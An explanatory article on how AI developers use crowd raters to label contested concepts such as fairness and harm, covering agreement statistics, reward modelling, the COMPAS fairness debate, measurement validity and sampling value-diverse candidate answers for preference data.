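# Measuring contested concepts such as fairness and harm with crowd annotation

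## How crowds supply judgments to AI systems

Crowd annotation collects human judgments in bulk. A developer or researcher splits a large body of material into items, pays many people, usually over the internet, to judge them, and uses the results to train or test a machine-learning system. Many of the questions, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, have fairly plain answers. AI developers also use crowd annotation to learn what people count as fair, offensive or harmful. These concepts are contested, meaning that competent people dispute their correct use because they hold different values. Someone still has to turn these disputes into data because a chatbot or content filter must treat a given message one way or another.

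A rater is a person who judges cases, which can be posts, prompts, chatbot replies or whole conversations. A label is one rater's recorded judgment of one case.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for something funny to say at an office dinner, and the chatbot offers a joke about a religious fast. The developer asks ten raters whether the joke is harmful. Four call it harmful and six do not.

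### From a concept to a trained model

Getting to that count, and from the count to a changed chatbot, takes seven steps.

1. Define the concept. The developer decides what "harmful" covers. Mocking believers may be enough, or the definition may require a call to mistreat them.
2. Choose the cases. The joke enters the batch because a user complained about it, or because a random draw picked it out.
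3. Word the question. "Is this reply harmful?" and "Would this reply hurt someone who keeps the fast?" could easily produce different counts for the same joke.
4. Recruit raters. The ten may include several people who keep the fast, or none.
5. Record the labels. Each rater picks "harmful" or "not harmful", and perhaps adds a reason.
6. Combine the labels. A majority vote turns the joke into "not harmful". A developer could also keep the split as it stands.
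7. Train or test a model on the result.

After a majority vote, an engineer who receives the finished file cannot tell that four people objected. Even with the count, the engineer would have to guess why the annotators split. The four may observe the fast, or they may have taken "harmful" to mean "rude" while the six took it to mean "dangerous". In that case the wording is at fault, and the two groups may not disagree about the joke. It is also possible that some of the ten clicked without reading.

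### What developers do with the judgments

The simplest use of crowd judgments is a content filter. Engineers train a model on thousands of labelled cases to estimate how likely raters are to call a new message harmful, and a platform then blocks or hides any message that scores above a cut-off. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an October 2026 essay in In These Times, former rater Krista Pawloski recalls that raters looked at hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, to train YouTube's video moderation.

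Developers also use this kind of label to test a chatbot's safety. Raters judge the chatbot's replies to a set of awkward prompts, and the developer calculates the share of replies they call harmful.

Yes-or-no labels are too coarse for training a chatbot, because two acceptable replies can differ a good deal in quality. Developers therefore collect preference comparisons. A rater sees one prompt with two or more candidate answers, such as the joke about the fast and another about the office coffee machine, and picks the best one or ranks them. Asking people to write the ideal reply would be better in principle, but it costs too much at scale. People are also often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives this justification, which is the usual one.

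Good comparisons are themselves slow and expensive to collect, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so people cannot judge every answer that a chatbot produces during training. A reward model stands in for them. This is a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, and engineers adjust it until its scores reproduce the raters' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

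probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A an even chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%. Once the reward model has been fitted, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

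The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for the rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumes all raters share the same underlying preference. If some raters reject the joke because they observe the fast, a reward model of this kind treats their choices as random variation around a common opinion.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Before relying on a batch of labels, researchers usually check how far the raters agree. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same label, but this is very misleading when one label is rare. The computational linguist Artstein gives the example of searching a text of over 19,000 words for passages about the renaming of genes, where only about 200 words qualify. If two raters each marked 200 words, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

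Chance-corrected measures compare the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that random labelling would have produced. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. The measure works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits crowd work, where few people label every item.

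Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, label ten cases. Suppose they are judging harm. Meg labels cases 2 and 9 harmful, Owen labels cases 1, 2, 3 and 6 harmful, and each labels the rest not harmful.

Meg and Owen differ on cases 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the observed disagreement is 4/10, or 0.40. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all twenty (fourteen "not harmful" and six "harmful") differ, which is 2 × (14/20) × (6/19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen match on 60% of the cases but do barely better than chance, because two people who both answer "not harmful" most of the time will often agree whatever the case.

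This correction can make a batch of labels look less reliable than the raw percentages suggest. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human raters on texts from a series of studies. In four of those studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the human raters' alpha was below 0.45 even though they agreed more than 85% of the time. With only 100 texts and so few positive labels, changing a single label could shift alpha substantially. The same problem is likely when measuring rare kinds of harm.

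Preference comparisons also tend to produce low agreement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who judged comparisons from an existing dataset reached an alpha of 0.25. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported with their own raters in 2022. Random choice between two answers would match 50% of the time. The original dataset included only one rater's choice per comparison, so its users could not have seen the disagreement.

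### Why low agreement looked like bad work

Content analysts conventionally rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. This convention is still in use. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how AI models reason about relationships between people, reports an alpha of 0.8125 and therefore treats its labels as reliable.

When alpha falls below the accepted threshold, researchers have traditionally suspected poor annotation. They assume that every case has one correct label, so if two raters differ, at least one must be wrong, and a low alpha indicates mistakes. They attribute these mistakes to vague instructions or poorly trained raters, both of which a project manager can fix. This reasoning is sensible for a task such as labeling a photograph of a dog.

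Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the premise for any task that involves interpreting meaning. They had asked raters how pairs of terms in medical sentences were related. All the raters agreed about a sentence describing antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over another, which said that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were in short supply. The second sentence suggests that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't state it, and the raters' disagreement reflected this vagueness. The finding applies only partly to the joke, because an unclear sentence differs from a dispute over values. But it does show that disagreement can contain information that a majority vote would discard.

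Aroyo and Welty still had a way to catch careless raters. They marked a rater as low quality if that person consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other rater. The four who objected to the joke would probably pass this test if they also agreed with one another on other cases, but a rater who was the only member of a small community in the pool might fail it.

Language processing researchers still remove disagreement between annotators, despite criticism of the practice. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, describes this as standard practice, whether through majority vote, adjudication or instructions designed to maximise agreement. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found disagreement treated as noise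 and raters as interchangeable. Because they openly criticise the practice and relied on thematic reading, their review is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

Guides to agreement statistics have become more careful. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) lists task subjectivity, poor instructions and insufficient training as possible causes of a low score, and reports that researchers dispute fixed thresholds. Alpha does not show which cause is responsible. It is also calculated over a whole batch, so a dataset with a respectable alpha can easily contain a joke that split its raters six to four. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning how closely repeating the annotation would reproduce the result, but raters can agree on labels that fail to capture harm.

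### Who does the judging

Developers find raters in three main ways. On open microtask markets, people with approved accounts choose small jobs from a list, and the developer pays per job. Survey panels record their members' backgrounds and invite a selected sample to take part. Contracted vendors recruit and manage raters to the developer's specifications.

The best-known open market was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and supplied many early machine-learning datasets. Amazon advertised it for simple data checks and for "more subjective tasks" such as content moderation. The company put the workforce at more than 500,000, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). These workers were never a representative sample of any public. Kauffman, who relied on the platform for full-time work and later organised its workers, recalls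 in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the work attracted people who needed to earn from home, such as carers, single parents and people with disabilities.

Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), its workers are also no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that companies used to order labels and human review. Amazon gave no specific reason, but TechRepublic notes that AI systems had taken over some of the simple jobs. Workers had also begun to pass their tasks to AI. A 2023 Swiss study estimated that up to 46% did so. Researchers can still use the datasets that Mechanical Turk produced, but they can no longer ask the same pool of workers about a label they doubt.

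Much of the work had already moved to competitors. Pawloski's essay in In These Times names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific as platforms that took a growing share of the market, and TechRepublic also lists Scale AI. According to Sacra's investor research report *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, Prolific started in 2014 as a source of identity-checked participants for academic studies and turned to AI data in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contracts with outside platforms. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for the platforms' workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour from a model.

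### Scale and fidelity

Whichever supplier they use, developers have a limited budget and must divide it between scale and fidelity. Scale is the number of cases, raters and rater communities that the data cover. Fidelity is how well the data preserve what people in each community mean by their judgments.

Suppose the developer can afford 10,000 labels. With one label per case, they cover 10,000 cases, but the label for the joke about the fast depends on which rater happens to see it. Aroyo and Welty described this as standard practice in 2015. Often more than 90% of the cases in a dataset had only one rater each, and several raters judged the rest so that researchers could measure agreement. For their own medical sentences, the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 raters per sentence. At that rate, 10,000 labels cover about 670 cases, and fidelity may still be poor. If none of the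 15 raters has ever met anyone who keeps the fast, they can agree perfectly about the joke and the developer still won't know how it sounds to people who keep it.

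## Why fairness and harm resist a fixed definition

A developer can find out how a joke about a fast sounds to people who keep that fast by recruiting some of them as raters. But recruiting them won't resolve disagreements between people who know all the relevant facts and hold different values. Philosophers discuss the way harm can depend on other people's practices under the term "social construction", and the clash of values under the term "contested concepts".

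### Social construction

A socially constructed concept gets its meaning from a community's shared practices and norms. John Searle's standard example, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), is money. A banknote can buy things only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle described the general pattern as "X counts as Y in context C". Insults fit this pattern fairly well. For example, waving a sandwich at a colleague usually counts as a friendly offer, but it counts as a taunt if the colleague is fasting.

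Some opinions about fairness and harm are still better than others. In Searle's terms, money exists only because of people's attitudes, but statements about it can still be objectively true or false. A forger who believes that home-printed notes are money is mistaken. An outsider who thinks nobody could mind the joke about the fast can be wrong in the same way.

Ian Hacking complained in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) that writers who call something socially constructed often leave unclear whether they mean the thing or the idea of it. They are usually claiming that it need not have existed, or could have been different. Lawyers and activists created the category of hate speech, for instance, and could have defined it differently, but the fear someone feels on opening a threatening message is real under any definition.

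A concept can be socially constructed without causing lasting disputes about its meaning. Football's offside rule is pure convention, yet players argue about whether someone was offside and hardly ever about what offside means.

### Gallie's contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to explain why some arguments about meaning never end even though both sides argue well. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team has its own style (one relies on speed, another on direction), and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. At any moment one team has the most supporters, and everyone can accept that team as the "effective champions", but the other teams' supporters still believe their own team plays best.

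Four conditions make a concept open to this kind of dispute. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently without contradicting themselves. The achievement must also be open to change as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can specify in advance. Gallie's fifth condition is that each side knows others contest its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria.

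Fairness readily meets all five conditions. To call a decision fair is to approve of it, and a lender who wants to be fair might care about merit, need, or spreading mistakes evenly. Social justice, one of Gallie's own examples, is closely related. It can be described as people getting what they have earned, or as everyone who co-operates getting the necessities of a worthwhile life. Gallie thought any serious morality contained both ideas, and pointed out that parents sometimes tell children to show their worth and at other times tell them to help the family.

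Harm fits Gallie's account less well, because it is a term of condemnation and Gallie wrote only about achievements that people value. Some later philosophers have extended the account to unfavourable concepts, although Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds no support for this in Gallie's text. With that extension, harm fits better, because it has parts, such as pain, lost opportunities and damaged standing, that people weigh differently. Gallie's fifth condition, that people know others dispute their use of the concept, may not hold in crowd work. Campaigners on either side of a content policy know each other's arguments, but a rater working alone who clicks "harmful" may not know that anyone would disagree.

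### Could it all be confusion?

Gallie considered the objection that the two sides are using one word for two different things and so have nothing to argue about. In his example, the supporters may be wrong to think that the teams are all playing the same game. He added two conditions to answer this objection. All the users must trace the concept back to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, such as a team whose play everyone once admired. It must also be plausible that competition between the users develops what was good in the exemplar better than agreement would.

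Pennanen calls the remaining objection the unity problem. If two groups apply a word by different criteria, they may have two different concepts. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends Gallie by emphasizing the shared exemplar. This defense is hard to apply to fairness, which has no founding instance that everyone could point to. Gallie was already stretching the requirement for an exemplar when he accepted a vague tradition of revolts against inequality as the exemplar for democracy. Two groups may share a concept if they agree on clear cases, such as that a judge who takes a bribe is unfair or that a broken leg is a harm.

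Researchers can also test whether a dispute is only about the meaning of a word by giving each meaning its own name and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If the ten raters of the joke had only read "harmful" differently, they would stop disagreeing once asked separately whether the joke is rude and whether it is dangerous. If all ten agree that it is rude but not dangerous, and still split over whether a chatbot should tell it, they disagree about values.

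### When fairness measures conflict

Statisticians have in effect run this check for fairness by giving the rival meanings separate names and formulas. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend.

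Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they occur together, using four quantities for each group:

- the base rate, p: the share of the group who reoffend
- the positive predictive value, PPV: the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend
- the false negative rate, FNR: the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag
- the false positive rate, FPR: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags

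Northpointe was defending predictive parity, which means equal PPV. ProPublica wanted error-rate balance, which means equal FPR and equal FNR.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

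FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

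People the tool flags as high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the positive predictive value at 0.8, but only if the tool missed 80% of group A's reoffenders instead of 20%. When the groups reoffend at different rates, all three measures can be equal across groups only in extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

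Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, the formula gives Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants if the positive predictive value and false negative rate are equal across the two groups. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

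Giving the competing definitions of fairness separate names did not end the argument over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) conclude that the argument was about values. One side wanted a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it, and the other wanted people of both races who do not reoffend to run the same risk of a wrong rating. Jacobs and Wallach add that COMPAS's makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. If police arrest one group more readily, the measured base rates of reoffending are also inaccurate.

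Both sides also assumed that a court should sort people by predicted risk. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) ask how someone would design such a system under each of six conceptions of justice. The socialist version starts from what detention takes away, such as work, a home and relationships. The capitalist version puts a price on liberty, much as American bail already does, and doesn't predict reoffending at all. Choosing an error rate would not settle a dispute between these two designs.

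### Two accounts of harm

Harm has no comparable set of formulas, but philosophers have proposed conflicting definitions. On the counterfactual account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to interests, meaning things in which a person has a stake, such as health, livelihood or privacy. He did not count passing hurt or offence as harm unless it set back such an interest.

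Suppose a woman who keeps the fast reads the joke about it and feels miserable for an hour. On the counterfactual account, the joke harmed her because it left her slightly worse off than she would have been otherwise. On Feinberg's account, it harmed her only if something more followed, such as colleagues starting to leave her out.

The verdicts can also be reversed. A chatbot might leak a user's diagnosis to an employer, who responds with lighter duties and better pay. The leak sets back the user's interest in privacy but leaves the user better off overall. A defender of the counterfactual account can reply that the leak did harm in one respect. That is reasonable, but a developer then has to tell raters whether "harmful" means harmful in any respect or harmful on balance.

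Everyday use of the word "harm" also changes over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" to describe how psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma, had spread to new kinds of event and to milder ones. Early research on bullying dealt with repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones at school. Later researchers applied the term to offices and the internet, and to behaviour that was less clearly repeated or intended. A wider concept can help people notice real suffering, so concept creep is not necessarily a mistake, but it means that careful raters ten years apart could label the same message differently.

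### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have long measured concepts that people dispute, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend that AI developers borrow a framework that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. It has four levels, which they illustrate with demeaning text:

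1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by "demeaning".
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, here a list of linguistic patterns such as comparing a social group to animals or to a disease.
3. The instrument is whatever produces the measurements, such as a question for raters or a trained classifier.
4. The measurements are the results for individual cases, such as a yes or no for each pattern in each chatbot reply.

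People can argue about whether a definition of fairness or harm is right separately from whether the instrument captures it. Community members and policymakers can debate the definition without knowing how a classifier works.

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go from a broad concept straight to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition and had to fill in the rest themselves. Some developers choose descriptive instructions because they want raters' own understandings, but each rater then defines the concept privately.

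Once researchers have defined a concept, they can ask how well an instrument measures it. An unreliable instrument gives different results when it measures the same thing repeatedly. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. But the concept itself can change between measurements, so concept creep would make even a sound harm label look unreliable if the measurements were far enough apart.

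Validity is how well a measurement captures its intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds. The failures in the right-hand column are invented examples.

| Validity | Question | How a harm label could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Recipes score as more harmful than death threats |
| Content | Does the instrument cover the whole definition and nothing else? | The definition includes threats, but the question mentions only insults |
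| Convergent | Do the results match established measures of the same concept? | The labels bear no relation to those of trained moderators |
| Discriminant | Is the instrument picking up a different concept? | Raters mark swearing, harmful or not |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the instrument left out? | "Harmful" messages draw no more complaints than others |
| Hypothesis | Do the results support well-founded hypotheses about the concept? | Targets of organised abuse appear to receive no more harm than anyone else |
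| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | A filter silences a community's jokes about itself |

An instrument can pass one validity check and fail another badly. Some American hospitals used software that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, because Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs. Convergent validity, or agreement with other measures, can be especially misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. Two sets of harm labels could likewise match just because they came from similar pools of raters.

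Contested concepts cause the most trouble for content validity, because no single instrument can cover conflicting meanings. Some research traditions therefore require agreement on one meaning before measurement begins. Jacobs and Wallach argue, more practically, that researchers should state which meaning they are using.

### Writing the definition with AI

Writing a systematized concept is slow, which is one reason people skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could produce a first draft. Their format, the concept spec, is a set of sentence patterns with slots. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hate expression] towards it. Each slot has a list of permitted values, such as religion for the group and a slur or negative stereotype for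 the expression, and the spec cites the theory behind each pattern. A joke that only teases people for being hungry at sunset probably wouldn't fit this pattern, and anyone who objects can at least see which line of the spec to dispute.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, both with a single prompt and in a chain of AI agents that reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts, then drafted and criticised the spec. For comparison, the researchers converted definitions from published papers into the same format. Two experts, both co-authors of the study, took one concept each and spent about 15 hours scoring the specs.

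The published definition, the single prompt's spec and the agent chain's spec all scored 1 out of 5 for clarity on hate-based rhetoric. On digital empathy, they scored 2, 4 and 1 respectively. The main fault in the AI drafts was inconsistency. One defined target groups by a list of characteristics, but its permitted values left out some of them and added migration status, which the definition had not mentioned. Another defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

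Agarwal and colleagues also labelled the same texts under different specs and measured how much one set of labels revealed about another, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for empathy. The specs for each concept were all attempts to define it, so a developer who picks one has already decided a good deal about what the data will contain. The study did not test whether raters produce better labels with a concept spec, and its simulated experts cannot stand in for the people whom hateful text targets.

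### Letting a survey choose

Someone has to choose the definition, and perhaps it should be the public. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, came close to trying this. They collected responses from 100 people recruited on Mechanical Turk for a scenario about predicting crime, and from another 100 people for one about predicting skin cancer. Each test showed two algorithms' predictions for ten fictional people, along with each person's race, gender and true outcome. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

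The researchers wanted to know which of four definitions best matched each person's choices:

- demographic parity: the algorithm flags the same share of each group
- error parity: it makes the same share of mistakes in each group
- false discovery parity: the same share of its flags are wrong in each group, which is equivalent to Northpointe's criterion
- false negative parity: it misses the same share of true cases in each group, which is half of what ProPublica wanted

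After each answer, a program updated the probability of each definition and picked the next test that would best separate the definitions. In simulations, about 20 tests chosen this way were enough, compared with at least 600 chosen at random.

The researchers had expected error rates to matter most for crime and equal accuracy to matter most for cancer, but demographic parity matched, with a likelihood above 80%, 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. False discovery parity matched 2% for crime and 0% for cancer, and false negative parity matched 4% and 0%. Chouldechova had left demographic parity out of her analysis because she found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

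Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Of the participants, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population, and 67% were aged 25 to 40, compared with 20%. Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four to judge, because it requires no attention to true outcomes. To check for this, the researchers showed all the relevant rates to another 20 people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched the responses of 17 of the 20 for crime, but only 9 for cancer.

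Studies that asked the question differently got different answers. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 members of the public considered fairness measures for credit ratings, and none put demographic parity first. Seven chose conditional statistical parity, the most popular measure, which compares groups only among people who are alike in relevant respects such as savings or employment. Srivastava and colleagues' tests did not include such details, so their participants could not have expressed that preference. A survey that allows each person only one definition also could not record the answer of one participant in *I think this is fair* (2025), who chose a different measure for each of four features of a loan application, including gender and being a foreign worker.

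A majority choice would still give a developer a public reason for adopting one definition and show which policies people are likely to accept. It would make that definition what Gallie calls the "effective champion", but it would give the minority no reason to think it the best one. It also wouldn't remove the conflict between the measures. In the worked example, demographic parity might mean flagging 350 people in each group of 1,000. Even a tool that ranked everyone perfectly would then miss 150 of group A's 500 reoffenders and wrongly flag 150 people in group B. Srivastava and colleagues' participants never had to weigh a loss of accuracy like this, because the two algorithms in each test were always equally accurate. In a separate survey, people had to trade overall accuracy against equal accuracy for men and women. They gave overall accuracy more weight for jail terms than for bail,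 and more for skin cancer than for flu.

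## Choosing the cases and wording the question

Like the people who took the fairness survey, raters in any task can express only the judgments the task allows. Which judgments it allows depends largely on which cases the developer shows them and what the developer asks.

### Why clear-cut cases hide disagreement

Raters rarely disagree about whether a death threat or a soup recipe is harmful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which raters agreed most at the two ends of a hate scale. It also cites a study of eight countries in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but those in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. A batch full of extreme cases will therefore produce high agreement even if raters disagree about harder ones.

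Suppose ten raters label 100 cases. They all agree on 90 clear cases, half of them harmful and half harmless, and split four to six on each of the other ten, as raters did on the joke about the fast. Krippendorff's alpha for this batch is 0.89, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. With 50 clear cases and 50 like the joke, alpha falls to 0.46, although the raters still split four to six on each hard case.

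The mix of cases usually depends on how the developer finds them. A random sample reflects what people post, but by one estimate fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful, so most of the budget would go to annotating harmless ones. Searching for hateful words is much cheaper, but it misses hatred expressed in ordinary vocabulary. Hate-speech detectors perform much worse on *HateDay* (2024), a dataset that represents a single day on Twitter, than on standard academic datasets.

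A developer can also select hard cases deliberately, as PluriHarms did with borderline prompts. This finds disagreement efficiently, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate how common disagreement is in ordinary use. For each case, the developer has to decide how much of the surrounding conversation to show raters. In one experiment, raters judged a larger share of comments toxic when they could see the context.

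### Candidate answers that are all alike

In preference comparisons, the developer has to choose candidate answers as well as prompts, and usually gets the answers from a language model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a rater who wants a religious one still has to pick among them, and the data will record a preference for, say, the shorter secular reply.

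To find out how serious this problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared what people want with what models write. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

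The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Every prompt came with four answers. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. The researchers left out choices of the default answer and averaged each person's remaining scores on each dimension.

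Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts in their own words. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it on the same scale. On the answers the researchers had labelled by hand, its scores matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

People's scores centred on "balanced", but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The models' English answers fell almost entirely into one combination, secular-rational with self-expression. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. The 41% describes people's average leanings, not the share of the models' answers they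 liked.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because only 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions and a typical participant therefore made only about 14 relevant choices. Such noise would not put all 21 models in the same corner, though. When answering in French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

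Developers typically show raters at most four candidate answers. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's choice of words more random, but the model can still give the same secular advice in different words. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

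### Negatively correlated sampling

The researchers' solution was to generate the answers together, so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and asks for four responses "that represent diverse values", with a marker at the start of each.
2. The model writes all four in a single output. It can take the earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones, so a secular first answer makes a religious second answer more likely.
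3. The developer splits the output at the markers and shows the answers to raters as separate candidates.

The instruction does not name any of the four values, yet coverage of traditional answers rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival-oriented answers from 30% to 53%. With independent sampling, if each answer had a 4% chance of being traditional, four answers would include one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴), and reaching 60% would take 23 answers, more than any rater would want to compare.

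The researchers then tested whether the wider choice of answers helps a model learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with a demographically balanced pool of raters and many conversations about values. They prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. A model rater (a language model used in place of a person) chose the answer that better fitted a given value, such as "traditional". The researchers trained models on these choices and measured how often each trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's.

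With independent samples, the fine-tuned models won close to half the time, about what chance would produce, even when the samples came from 21 models. With negatively correlated samples, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same model rater chose the training answers and graded the results, so the comparison between sampling methods is fair because any errors in its judgment apply to all three. But the rater's choices were unusually simple because they were based on a single value, and the experiment did not test whether people would like the retrained models.

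Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The raters were 3,603 paid people in the same five countries, separate from the 15,000 survey participants. For the first message in each conversation, they chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. PRISM, by contrast, has 27,172 comparisons and one rater per prompt.

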